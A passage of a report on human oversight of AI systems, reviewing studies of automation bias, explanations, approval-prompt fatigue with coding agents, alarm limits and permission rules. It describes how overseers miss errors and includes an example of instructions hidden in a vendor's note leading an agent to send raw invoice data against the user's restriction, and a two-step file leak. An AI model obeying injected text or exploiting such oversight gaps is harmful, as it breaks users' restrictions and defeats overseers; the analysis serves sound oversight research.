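Real overseers can score well below the invented ones in the table. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos on ten dimensions. They then saw an AI judge's scores for the same videos, in which the researchers had planted 26 valid errors of at least two points on a five-point scale. The researchers told them that the AI could be wrong but did not mention planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the sound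 scores. This gives a d′ of about 1.1 and a criterion of about 0.7, so they were less sensitive than the caseworkers in the example and nearly as reluctant to flag errors as those using interface B. Few overseers have time to rate every case themselves first, as these experts did.

A small test can mislead because an overseer may catch every planted error, in which case the hit rate is 100% and the z-score of that rate is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of planted errors, so ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%.

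### How many errors people miss

People often miss errors when an output looks finished and nothing signals a fault. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it broke a requirement but still passed the automatic checks. The instructions said that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. Self-described beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though only seven participants were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

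The programmers mostly did not know that they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work were more informative, averaging 4.1 when they caught the defect and 3.5 when they missed it. These ratings tracked changes in one person's behaviour but did not show which programmers were more thorough than others. An interface that asks overseers how closely they checked a particular solution may therefore collect more useful information than one that asks whether they are sure of it.

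Visible failures made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had visibly failed its checks, but one of 11 when a sound task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is imprecise. Feedback may have helped more. Dissanayake and colleagues showed all participants their results after three tasks, and the catch rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Every participant had both feedback and practice by then, so the improvement could be due to either or both.

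In those tasks people failed to look for an error, but automation bias can also lead them to abandon a correct judgement because the system disagrees. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known demonstration, a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% and 46% correctly. The gap between each pair of figures reflects both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. In daily work, users would probably stop trusting a product that was wrong this often.

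*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) compares the same people's accuracy before and after they saw an AI's feedback on X-ray images. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). At the whole group's rates, the feedback would raise average accuracy as long as the AI was right in more than about 26% of cases. A hospital that measured only joint accuracy could therefore record an improvement while its staff became worse at catching the AI's errors.

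Overseers who recognise the right answer do not always act on it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes a simulation in which an AI sometimes gave trainee doctors in breast imaging a wrong estimate of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where the trainees had put the image in the correct category, they still chose the patient's treatment to fit the AI's wrong estimate. A test that only asks overseers whether they noticed a problem will therefore overstate how many errors they correct.

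The effort a correction takes also affects whether people make it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they held a favourable view of AI. This supports the earlier concern about offices where staff can accept the software's output with one click but must write a page to reject it.

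### Confidence displays

Displaying a system's uncertainty could in principle direct the overseer's attention to doubtful outputs. The results depend on what the displayed uncertainty refers to. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment on decisions made with a language model, compared marks on individual tokens (words or fragments of words), marks on relations within the answer, and a single rating for the whole output. The token-level marks raised people's agreement with the model without improving their ability to detect its errors, which looks like a shift in what signal detection theory calls the criterion, here the threshold for accepting an output.

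People who saw the relation-level marks clicked fewer links, ran fewer web searches, and said they relied more on the AI. They seem to have treated the marks as a replacement for checking. This is a problem for an overseer, because the marks come from the same system whose errors the overseer is supposed to catch, and they give no warning when the system produces a wrong answer with high confidence. Both the relation-level marks and the whole-output rating also lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. Lower confidence may make people more careful, but it doesn't show that they caught more errors.

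People can learn to interpret even a misleading confidence score. *Learning to Trust* (2026) tested AI confidence scores that were too high, too low or reversed (more confident answers were more likely to be wrong). In all of these conditions, participants became more accurate over the trials and better at telling good advice from bad. This gain in sensitivity presumably requires people to find out which answers were right. A caseworker who wrongly refuses a benefit might learn of the error on appeal months later, or never. An office that adopts a confidence display therefore has good reason to give staff practice cases with known answers.

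### Explanations and evidence

Explanations should help overseers catch errors by letting them follow the system's reasoning. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on a screen for reviewing a web-browsing AI agent's work. The original screen listed every step with screenshots. The redesign added the task's requirements, each marked with a tick, a question mark or a cross, and the agent's assumptions, all linked to the relevant steps. Twelve employees of a technology firm judged four answers with each screen, and half of the answers were wrong.

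Participants judged 73% of the answers correctly with the old screen and 77% with the new one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' subgroup averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either screen, so the slight gain came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers. Participants did find errors faster with the new screen, taking 230 seconds for each wrong answer caught instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence in that decision was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6 with the old screen.

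The ticks may be part of the reason, because the screen showed a green tick even next to requirements that the agent wrongly classed as met. Participants also defended wrong answers by saying that the steps made sense, which is a natural mistake when a summary lists sensible steps without showing that the agent carried one out badly. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, though it gives no reason to assume one.

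A larger gap between confidence and accuracy would have been unsurprising, given other results from 2026. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then after seeing the AI's prediction, then after seeing its explanation. The prediction raised their accuracy to 49.8%. The explanation did not raise accuracy further (it was 48.8%), but it raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81.

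Explanations do not always have even this effect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared two kinds of explanation with no explanation among roughly 200 people, and found no difference in their confidence or in how much they said they relied on the AI. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, participants agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without fairness explanations and 56.6% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study used this figure to measure automation bias, but it counts agreement with both right and wrong advice, so a fall is an improvement only if it comes from people rejecting wrong advice.

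*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measures separately how often explanations persuade people to go along with the AI when it is right and when it is wrong. Among people without AI experience, text explanations persuaded 76.7% when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. Among people with AI experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%, so they were harder to persuade but somewhat better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. Bar charts, however, misled the experienced group more often than any other format did. A provider who tests explanations on its own engineers could therefore pick a format that misleads caseworkers.

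One form of help, which left out the AI's conclusion, improved people's judgements without making them worse when the AI was wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked crowd workers whether sentences written by the AI model Gemini were accurate. A separate AI assistant had researched each sentence. Ten groups of about 72 people saw different parts of its work, or none of it.

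On the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was lowest, people without help were right 69.3% of the time, and people who saw only search results and quotations from the sources were right 73.3% of the time. When the assistant's verdict, which this second group did not see, was correct, the quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, the two groups did about equally well (61.5% without help and 64.0% with quotations). People who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict were right about 85% of the time when the verdict was correct, but did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong, even when a confidence score was added.

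A debate format, in which the assistant argued for both answers, neither helped nor harmed. Jain and colleagues suspect people may have ignored it.

The advantage of showing evidence did not last. When the researchers tested the same pool of workers again, who were now more practised, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a measurable difference on the hard cases, and the full display with verdict and confidence now lowered accuracy below the unaided level. A provider that tests its screen only with newcomers may therefore ship a feature that makes experienced overseers less accurate.

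### Judging before seeing the advice

If the AI's conclusion misleads people, the interface could withhold it until they have reached their own. This is an example of a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people think for themselves. *To Trust or to Think* (Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, 2021) found that such features can reduce over-reliance on AI.

More recent results suggest that making an initial decision before seeing an AI's advice gives limited protection against its errors. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people labelled news articles, saw an AI's label with an explanation, and then labelled the articles again. When the AI's label completely contradicted the reference labels, participants' agreement with the reference fell from 26% to 18%. Their confidence rose whether the AI was right or wrong. This before-and-after comparison cannot show whether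 participants would have done even worse if they had seen the AI's advice from the start.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each extra point of confidence in their first answer cut people's odds of switching to a conflicting AI recommendation by about 42%. This helps them catch the system's errors if the confident people are also the ones who are right, but otherwise it leads them to keep wrong answers.

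*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders. Seventy doctors worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis first, and the other gave its own diagnosis first. The doctors scored 85% with the AI first and 82% with the AI second, compared with 75% using conventional resources only. The three-point difference between the orders could be due to chance, and the trial was designed to detect only gaps of about ten points or more. The doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

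The trial scored the quality of the diagnosis, not how often either group caught the AI's mistakes, which is the overseer's job. The AI scored about 90% on its own, so the doctors gained by following it early. The result is therefore weak evidence against judging first.

In the trial, the doctor's answer apparently influenced the AI's supposedly independent list of diagnoses, a flaw that designers can fix. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first and 3% of the time when the AI went first. The doctor learns very little from agreement that the doctor's own answer helped produce. For the second opinion to be independent, the software has to withhold the doctor's answer until the AI has produced its own.

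A more radical design gives no recommendation. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) had 290 people decide whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, some got tools for exploring the evidence without a recommendation, and some got no help. A hit here means correctly saying that a theme is present, so sensitivity measures how well people do the task, not how well they catch the AI's errors.

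Sensitivity and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The recommendation lowered the criterion by 0.19, and adding an explanation lowered it by 0.34, so people accepted a theme on weaker evidence. People who had only the exploration tools kept a criterion close to that of unaided people, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who got only a recommendation. Knowledge of the task improved sensitivity but did not prevent the shift in criterion.

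Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias, but it may not be harmful. Unaided participants were very reluctant to accept a theme, with a criterion of about 1.2, and the recommendation moved them towards neutral. That would be dangerous where a false accusation is worse than a missed one, but could be an improvement in other settings. An organisation that compares only accuracy before and after introducing recommendations would not notice that its staff now apply a different standard of evidence.

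People and AI systems can also judge cases separately, with software combining their judgements or dividing the cases between them. Jain and colleagues let their AI assistant decide the sentences it was confident about and sent the other 280 of 1,918 to people, taking the majority verdict of several raters. Accuracy was 87.7% for the AI alone, 89.3% with the raters, and 91.3% when the raters saw the quoted evidence.

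Showing people only the outputs the AI is less confident about raises joint accuracy, but it limits oversight. The AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, and only about 111 of those were among the 280 that people saw. Even perfect raters would have caught fewer than half of the AI's errors, because the rest were in outputs the AI was confident about. An organisation that routes work this way also needs to check a random sample of the confident outputs.

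### The Joint Research Centre experiment

In all these experiments, each case has a correct answer. Discrimination is harder to catch because a single decision to hire a man over a woman may be sound. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, studied how professionals oversee an AI system that discriminates. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

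First, 528 members of the public did timed sums and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers then trained AI models to predict the results from personal characteristics. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly. The "fair" models left both out. Each professional then chose whom to hire or lend to in each of 12 pairs of applicants, either alone or with advice from one of the two kinds of model. Their pay depended on how the people they chose had actually performed.

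The interface was fairly transparent. It showed a grade for every characteristic, so a user of the generic model could see that a man received a double plus for his gender and a woman a double minus. The researchers also told these users that the model took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory advice as readily as the fair advice. Without AI, they had slightly favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model it turned into discrimination against women. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italian applicants. The fair model reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality, partly because the professionals' own preferences influenced their choices equally whichever model they used. Both Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants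 of their own nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software, rather than automation bias. The professionals often ignored the AI's advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. But the advice influenced them enough to reverse the direction of gender bias over the whole set of decisions. Overseers can override a system often and still pass on its bias if their overrides don't target the biased cases.

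The payment scheme probably made things worse. The generic models were more accurate than the fair models (about 91% compared with 84.5%), and participants earned nothing for being fair, so an overseer who corrected for discrimination could expect to lose money. This incentive may be realistic, since participants said in follow-up interviews that they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

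The experiment suggests that a warning and a breakdown of the grades are not enough to stop discrimination. Someone who looks at one pair at a time cannot see a pattern that exists only across many pairs. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the experiment, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and potential biases. The display suggested earlier for the benefits model, which breaks down overturned advice by type of applicant, would be one way to do this. The experiment did not test such a display, so it is unknown whether it would lead overseers to correct the right cases.

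## Efficiency: how much time and attention oversight takes

Checking an AI system's work takes time and attention, and organisations have limited amounts of both. As the Avola example showed, a faster review can improve the efficiency figure while letting more errors through.

Approval prompts, in which an AI system asks a person to allow or refuse its next action, raise the same problem. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four versions of a prompt on 80 volunteers. The volunteers supervised an AI agent, a system that takes its own series of actions to complete a task, as it handled email, documents and purchasing. Each volunteer made 12 decisions. In six of them, the proposed action broke a restriction the agent's user had set at the start.

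In the paper's main example, a user asks the agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and ask for approval to send it to the auditor. The auditor is a permitted recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a person can spot the problem only by knowing what the agent did earlier.

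Twenty people used each version of the prompt.

| What the screen showed | Median time per decision | Unsafe actions approved | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 16.3 s | 55.0% | 27.3 |
| The exact details of the action as well | 23.4 s | 43.3% | 31.6 |
| The details, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 38.6 s | 32.5% | 44.3 |
| The same facts as the full log, organised around the action's consequence | 33.2 s | 24.2% | 43.0 |

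If we treat the medians as averages, people spent about 72 seconds for each unsafe action they stopped with the short description and about 88 seconds with the consequence screen. The short description is more efficient by this ratio, but the ratio doesn't include the harm from unsafe actions that people miss. People with the short description let through 66 of 120 unsafe actions, compared with 29 for the consequence screen.

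People using the consequence screen took about 68 minutes longer across the group's 240 decisions and stopped 37 more unsafe actions, which is about 110 seconds per extra action stopped. So if an unsafe action takes more than about two minutes to fix, the slower screen saves time overall. They also refused seven more legitimate actions, and the calculation should include the time lost to those refusals.

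### Measuring mental workload

Two reviews can take the same time but demand very different amounts of concentration. The workload scores in the table come from the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After finishing a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their own performance, effort and frustration, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Higher ratings mean a greater load, so a high rating for performance means the person thinks they did badly.

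Suppose a caseworker who has spent a morning checking AI advice gives these ratings:

- mental demand 70
- physical demand 10
- time pressure 60
- performance 30
- effort 65
- frustration 35

The raw score is the average, 45. In the original version of the questionnaire, the caseworker also looks at each of the 15 possible pairs of the six factors and picks the one that added more to the workload. If mental demand wins five comparisons, time pressure four, effort three, frustration two, performance one and physical demand none, the weighted score is 59. Many researchers skip the comparisons to save time, as Hossain and colleagues did, so scores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same version.

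NASA-TLX has no pass mark, and a low score can be a bad sign. The short description had by far the lowest workload score in the experiment because it gave people little to think about, and they approved most of the unsafe actions. Very low workload can also cause boredom, which is another problem in oversight. The score is more useful for choosing between screens when people catch about the same number of errors with each. The consequence screen and the full log were about equally demanding, but people decided roughly five seconds faster with the consequence screen. These scores come from a session of about 20 minutes, so they don't show how demanding the screens would be over a working week.

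An employer that asks staff only whether an AI tool saves effort can also miss the work of overseeing it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, which are AI agents that write software and run commands on a computer. Of these, 83% agreed that agents had reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half of the developers gave both answers. The most demanding activities included reviewing code they had not written and keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents.

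### Alarm limits in industrial control rooms

Operators at refineries and power stations faced the problem of limited attention decades before people began overseeing AI agents. They watch a process that mostly controls itself and rely on alarms to know when to step in. Adding an alarm in software costs almost nothing, so engineers added them freely until operators could no longer keep up.

Two documents set most of the industry's expectations. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association first published its guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999 and released a fourth edition in late 2024, according to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024). The International Society of Automation first issued its standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009 and updated it in 2016. ISA-18.2 has also been adopted as an international standard, IEC 62682.

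*Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre, brings together targets from the 2013 edition of the guide and the 2016 edition of the standard.

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| New alarms per operator console in ten minutes, on average | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
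| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Priority of alarms | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | A large departure from this split |

An alarm flood is a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can handle them. It typically starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when fewer than five arrive in ten minutes.

The limit of one alarm in ten minutes is based on how long a response takes. The IChemE Safety Centre expects an operator to need about ten minutes to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the process recover. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response, and that operators should have enough time to carry it out before the situation gets worse. A message that calls for no response should not be an alarm. Under this principle, a welfare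 office should not alert caseworkers that an application is "unusual" unless it has also decided what they should do next, such as checking the applicant's income records.

Even at the target peak of ten alarms in ten minutes, operators have only a minute for each, so they have to know which to deal with first. If 5% of alarms are high priority, usually no more than one of the ten will be. If engineers mark half of all alarms as high priority, about five of the ten will be, and the priority labels won't help the operator choose between them.

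According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, the numbers come largely from the practical experience of the companies that sat on the committees. The magazine gives 12 alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long term. The IChemE Safety Centre intends its benchmarks for large plants with central control rooms and tells other industries to adjust them.

### The Milford Haven refinery

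On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires hit the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. According to the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), staff had faced a barrage of alarms for the previous five hours. *Better Alarm Handling*, an HSE information sheet from 2000, reports that the two operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion.

The two operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. They had 22 minutes of working time between them. At ten minutes for a full response, that was enough to deal with two alarms.

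Besides the number of alarms, HSE's case summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists several other causes of the accident, including poor maintenance, control panel graphics that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down. The missing overview made the alarm overload worse, because operators who cannot see the state of the whole plant have to work it out from individual alarms. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that operators in this position are likely to stop using the alarms and look for the cause by other means.

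Averages can hide this kind of failure. A monthly target of keeping alarm floods below 1% of the time allows almost 7.2 hours of flooding in a 30-day month, so a refinery could go through five hours like those at Milford Haven and still meet it. This is why a plant also needs a limit on the peak alarm rate, and why the IChemE Safety Centre uses separate measures for stable operation and for upsets. An AI system that sends ten alerts on a normal day and 500 on the day something goes wrong needs both kinds of measure too.

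Some plants have had far too many alarms even over a whole shift. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* describes a case where investigators at the oil company Esso counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift, compared with the 72 that the target rate would have produced.

### How often people stop a dangerous command

Unlike an alarm, an approval prompt makes the agent stop and wait for an answer. The overseer cannot fall behind as the Milford Haven operators did, but each unanswered prompt delays the work, which puts pressure on the overseer to answer quickly. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a developer said that approving requests defeats the purpose of a faster tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

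Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) includes the largest test of what people do under this pressure. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment, not on the testers' own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary approval prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

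Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

This decline fits the common explanation of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as requests pile up. But fatigue cannot be the main reason for the low catch rate, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. If everyone had performed as well as the early group, the overall catch rate would have risen only from 13.6% to 17%. Fewer prompts might prevent the later decline, but something else has to change for people to catch most dangerous commands.

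The experiment provides limited evidence about daily work. The testers had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers at work, although knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful. Those who had answered 50 prompts may also have clicked faster from the start, in which case part of the decline reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue. Anthropic does not report how often testers refused safe commands, so readers cannot tell whether testers failed to recognise danger or were reluctant to refuse, a distinction that signal detection theory requires. The company also had an interest in the result, since it was justifying a switch from manual approval to an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

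Independent surveys from 2026 also point to weak attention, though they rely on developers' self-reports. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share ranged by type from 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, external services or connected tools.

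General conscientiousness doesn't seem to stop people much from approving agents' actions without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved some type of action this way, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to often approve some type of action without close review (70%) than those who didn't (43%). This association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, a check they made because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more. A training course that only describes the dangers may therefore change little.

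### What a high approval rate shows

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. But users who review prompts carefully could also approve that many.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, five of which are dangerous. One developer refuses all five, along with 25 harmless requests that do not suit the task. Another refuses 30 harmless requests and approves all five dangerous ones. Both have an approval rate of 97%, even though only the first caught the dangerous requests. A third developer who refused only the five dangerous requests would make no mistakes and have an approval rate of 99.5%.

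Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If so, the approval rate mainly reflects how many requests deserve approval. Testers' approval of the planted command is much better evidence of inattention, because every tester who saw it should have refused it.

Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may well read plans more closely, but they also have more reasons to reject them, since a plan can be safe and still be incomplete or take an approach the developer dislikes. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervened, 65% mentioned an agent that had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, 54% mentioned a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. The first two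 problems are often visible in a plan, so users would likely reject plans more often even if they gave plans and commands equal attention.

### The cost of review over a working day

Anthropic puts the number of permission decisions at dozens or hundreds a day. The time they take is easy to work out:

daily review time = number of prompts × (time to decide + time to get back to work)

The following table leaves out the time it takes to get back to work. The two longer decision times are the medians for the short description and the consequence screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. The three-second glance is an assumption.

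| Time to decide | 50 prompts a day | 200 prompts a day | 400 prompts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 16.3 seconds | 14 minutes | 54 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 33.2 seconds | 28 minutes | 1 hour 51 minutes | 3 hours 41 minutes |

If a developer also needs 15 seconds to refocus after each interruption, 200 prompts add another 50 minutes. With the consequence screen, approvals would take up a third of an eight-hour day, which few employers would accept and few developers would keep up.

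The benefit also shrinks when dangerous requests are rare. In the experiment, where half of the proposed actions were unsafe, people spent 110 more seconds with the consequence screen for each extra unsafe action they stopped. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and a developer answers 200 prompts a day, the consequence screen adds 56 minutes a day, or about 4.7 hours for each dangerous request. It raises the chance of stopping that request by about 31 percentage points, so each extra dangerous request stopped takes roughly 15 hours.

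Spending fifteen hours to stop one command is worthwhile if the command would have deleted a company's customer database, but not if it would have overwritten a temporary file. The real figure is probably higher, because people who expect half of all requests to be unsafe are likely to be more alert than people who see one unsafe request in a thousand. The volunteers with the short description stopped only 45% of unsafe actions, but still more than three times the rate among Anthropic's testers, who faced one dangerous command in a whole session.

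At 200 prompts in eight hours, a developer answers about four every ten minutes, twice the alarm rate that counts as poor in a control room. The comparison is rough because approving a command takes seconds, not ten minutes, but an organisation can use the reasoning behind the alarm limit to set its own. If it is willing to spend 10% of the working day on approvals, it has 48 minutes, enough for about 87 careful decisions at 33.2 seconds each. If a system requires more approvals than that, the organisation needs to allow more time or reduce the number of prompts.

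### Fewer prompts

The most direct way to reduce the number of questions an agent asks is to let people set standing rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants approved or refused each action. Others first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

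The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. But once Yan included the time people spent setting the rules, total time was not reliably lower. Participants with rules also blocked about 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points).

Badly chosen "allow" rules explain little of this. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which sent the decisions back to them one at a time. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, they explicitly approved 133, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. They may have felt that they had already dealt with the risk by writing the rules, but the experiment can't confirm this because the designs differed in several ways.

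People who rely on standing rules lose the chance to judge each action in its circumstances, and people under pressure tend to write broad rules. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that automatically approves some commands, and that most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost any command. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so software that turns repeated approval into a standing permission could make a tired person's habit permanent.

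Another way to reduce prompts is to confine the agent to an isolated environment where mistakes do little damage. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission in such an environment. Isolation doesn't depend on anyone's attention, but it rules out tasks that need live data or outside services, unless the agent asks before accessing anything outside the environment.

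### Grouped prompts

A system can also collect several actions and ask about them together at a checkpoint. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes an experiment with 48 participants that compared confirming an agent's work at intermediate points with confirming it only at the end. Intermediate confirmation cut task completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. It presumably saves work because the agent builds less on a mistake that is caught early. This result doesn't show that checkpoints are better than a prompt for every action, because the comparison was with a single check at the end.

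A checkpoint after the actions comes too late to prevent them, so it is acceptable only when someone can undo them. If the checkpoint comes before the actions, the overseer may have to spot one dangerous command among nine routine ones. Summaries reduce the reading but can hide important details. In the web agent's interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied, users can collapse the actions under each step of the plan and read a summary instead. A summary of the invoice task might accurately describe the agent preparing a report for the auditor without mentioning the raw rows.

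### Ranking by risk

People already rank requests informally. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. An interface could rank requests systematically and interrupt the overseer only for the riskiest actions. If it applied the alarm guidance and gave 5% of 200 daily requests high priority, the overseer would have ten decisions a day. At three minutes each, these would take 30 minutes, less than the 54 minutes for 200 short prompts.

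The overseer never sees a dangerous request that the software ranks too low. The share of dangerous requests that the two stop together is

share ranked high × share of those that the overseer refuses

If the ranking puts 90% of dangerous requests in the top group and the overseer refuses 70% of these, the overseer stops 63% of all dangerous requests. If the ranking puts only half of them in the top group, that falls to 35%, however much time the overseer has for each decision. Both figures would be well above the 13.6% in Anthropic's test, but nobody has shown that people who see ten serious requests a day would refuse 70% of the dangerous ones.

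Requests are hardest to rank when the danger lies in a sequence of actions. An agent that reads a confidential file and later sends a message can leak the contents through two requests that each look routine. Almost all the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, which seems sensible for a single action, but a ranking based on the type of action would miss such a leak. To rank these requests correctly, the software has to track where the contents of each file came from.

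### Reviewing plans

Reviewing a plan replaces many short decisions with one longer one. Five plans a day at three minutes each would take 15 minutes. The overseer can correct a misunderstanding before the agent starts work and judge whether the steps make sense together, which is difficult from a series of separate commands.

A plan shows only what the agent intends to do at the start. In the invoice example, the plan would have been to reconcile the invoices and send the totals, and any reviewer should have approved it. The problem arose later, when the agent read the vendor's note. Plan review therefore cannot replace checking what the agent does, particularly when it reads material from strangers.

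### More informative prompts

The other remedies reduce the number of decisions, but Anthropic's early-session results suggest that people also need to make each decision better. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Showing them the exact details, the user's restriction and the log together reduced unsafe approvals from 55.0% to 32.5%. Organising the same facts around the consequence reduced them to 24.2%, but after adjustment this further reduction was uncertain, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more.

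The screen with the best results showed, in one statement, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor. It did not label this a violation, so people had to compare the statement with the user's restriction, which appeared on the same screen. They could also open the records behind the statement. But when a violation depended on several linked steps, people with this screen approved seven of 30 unsafe actions, the same number as people with the full log.

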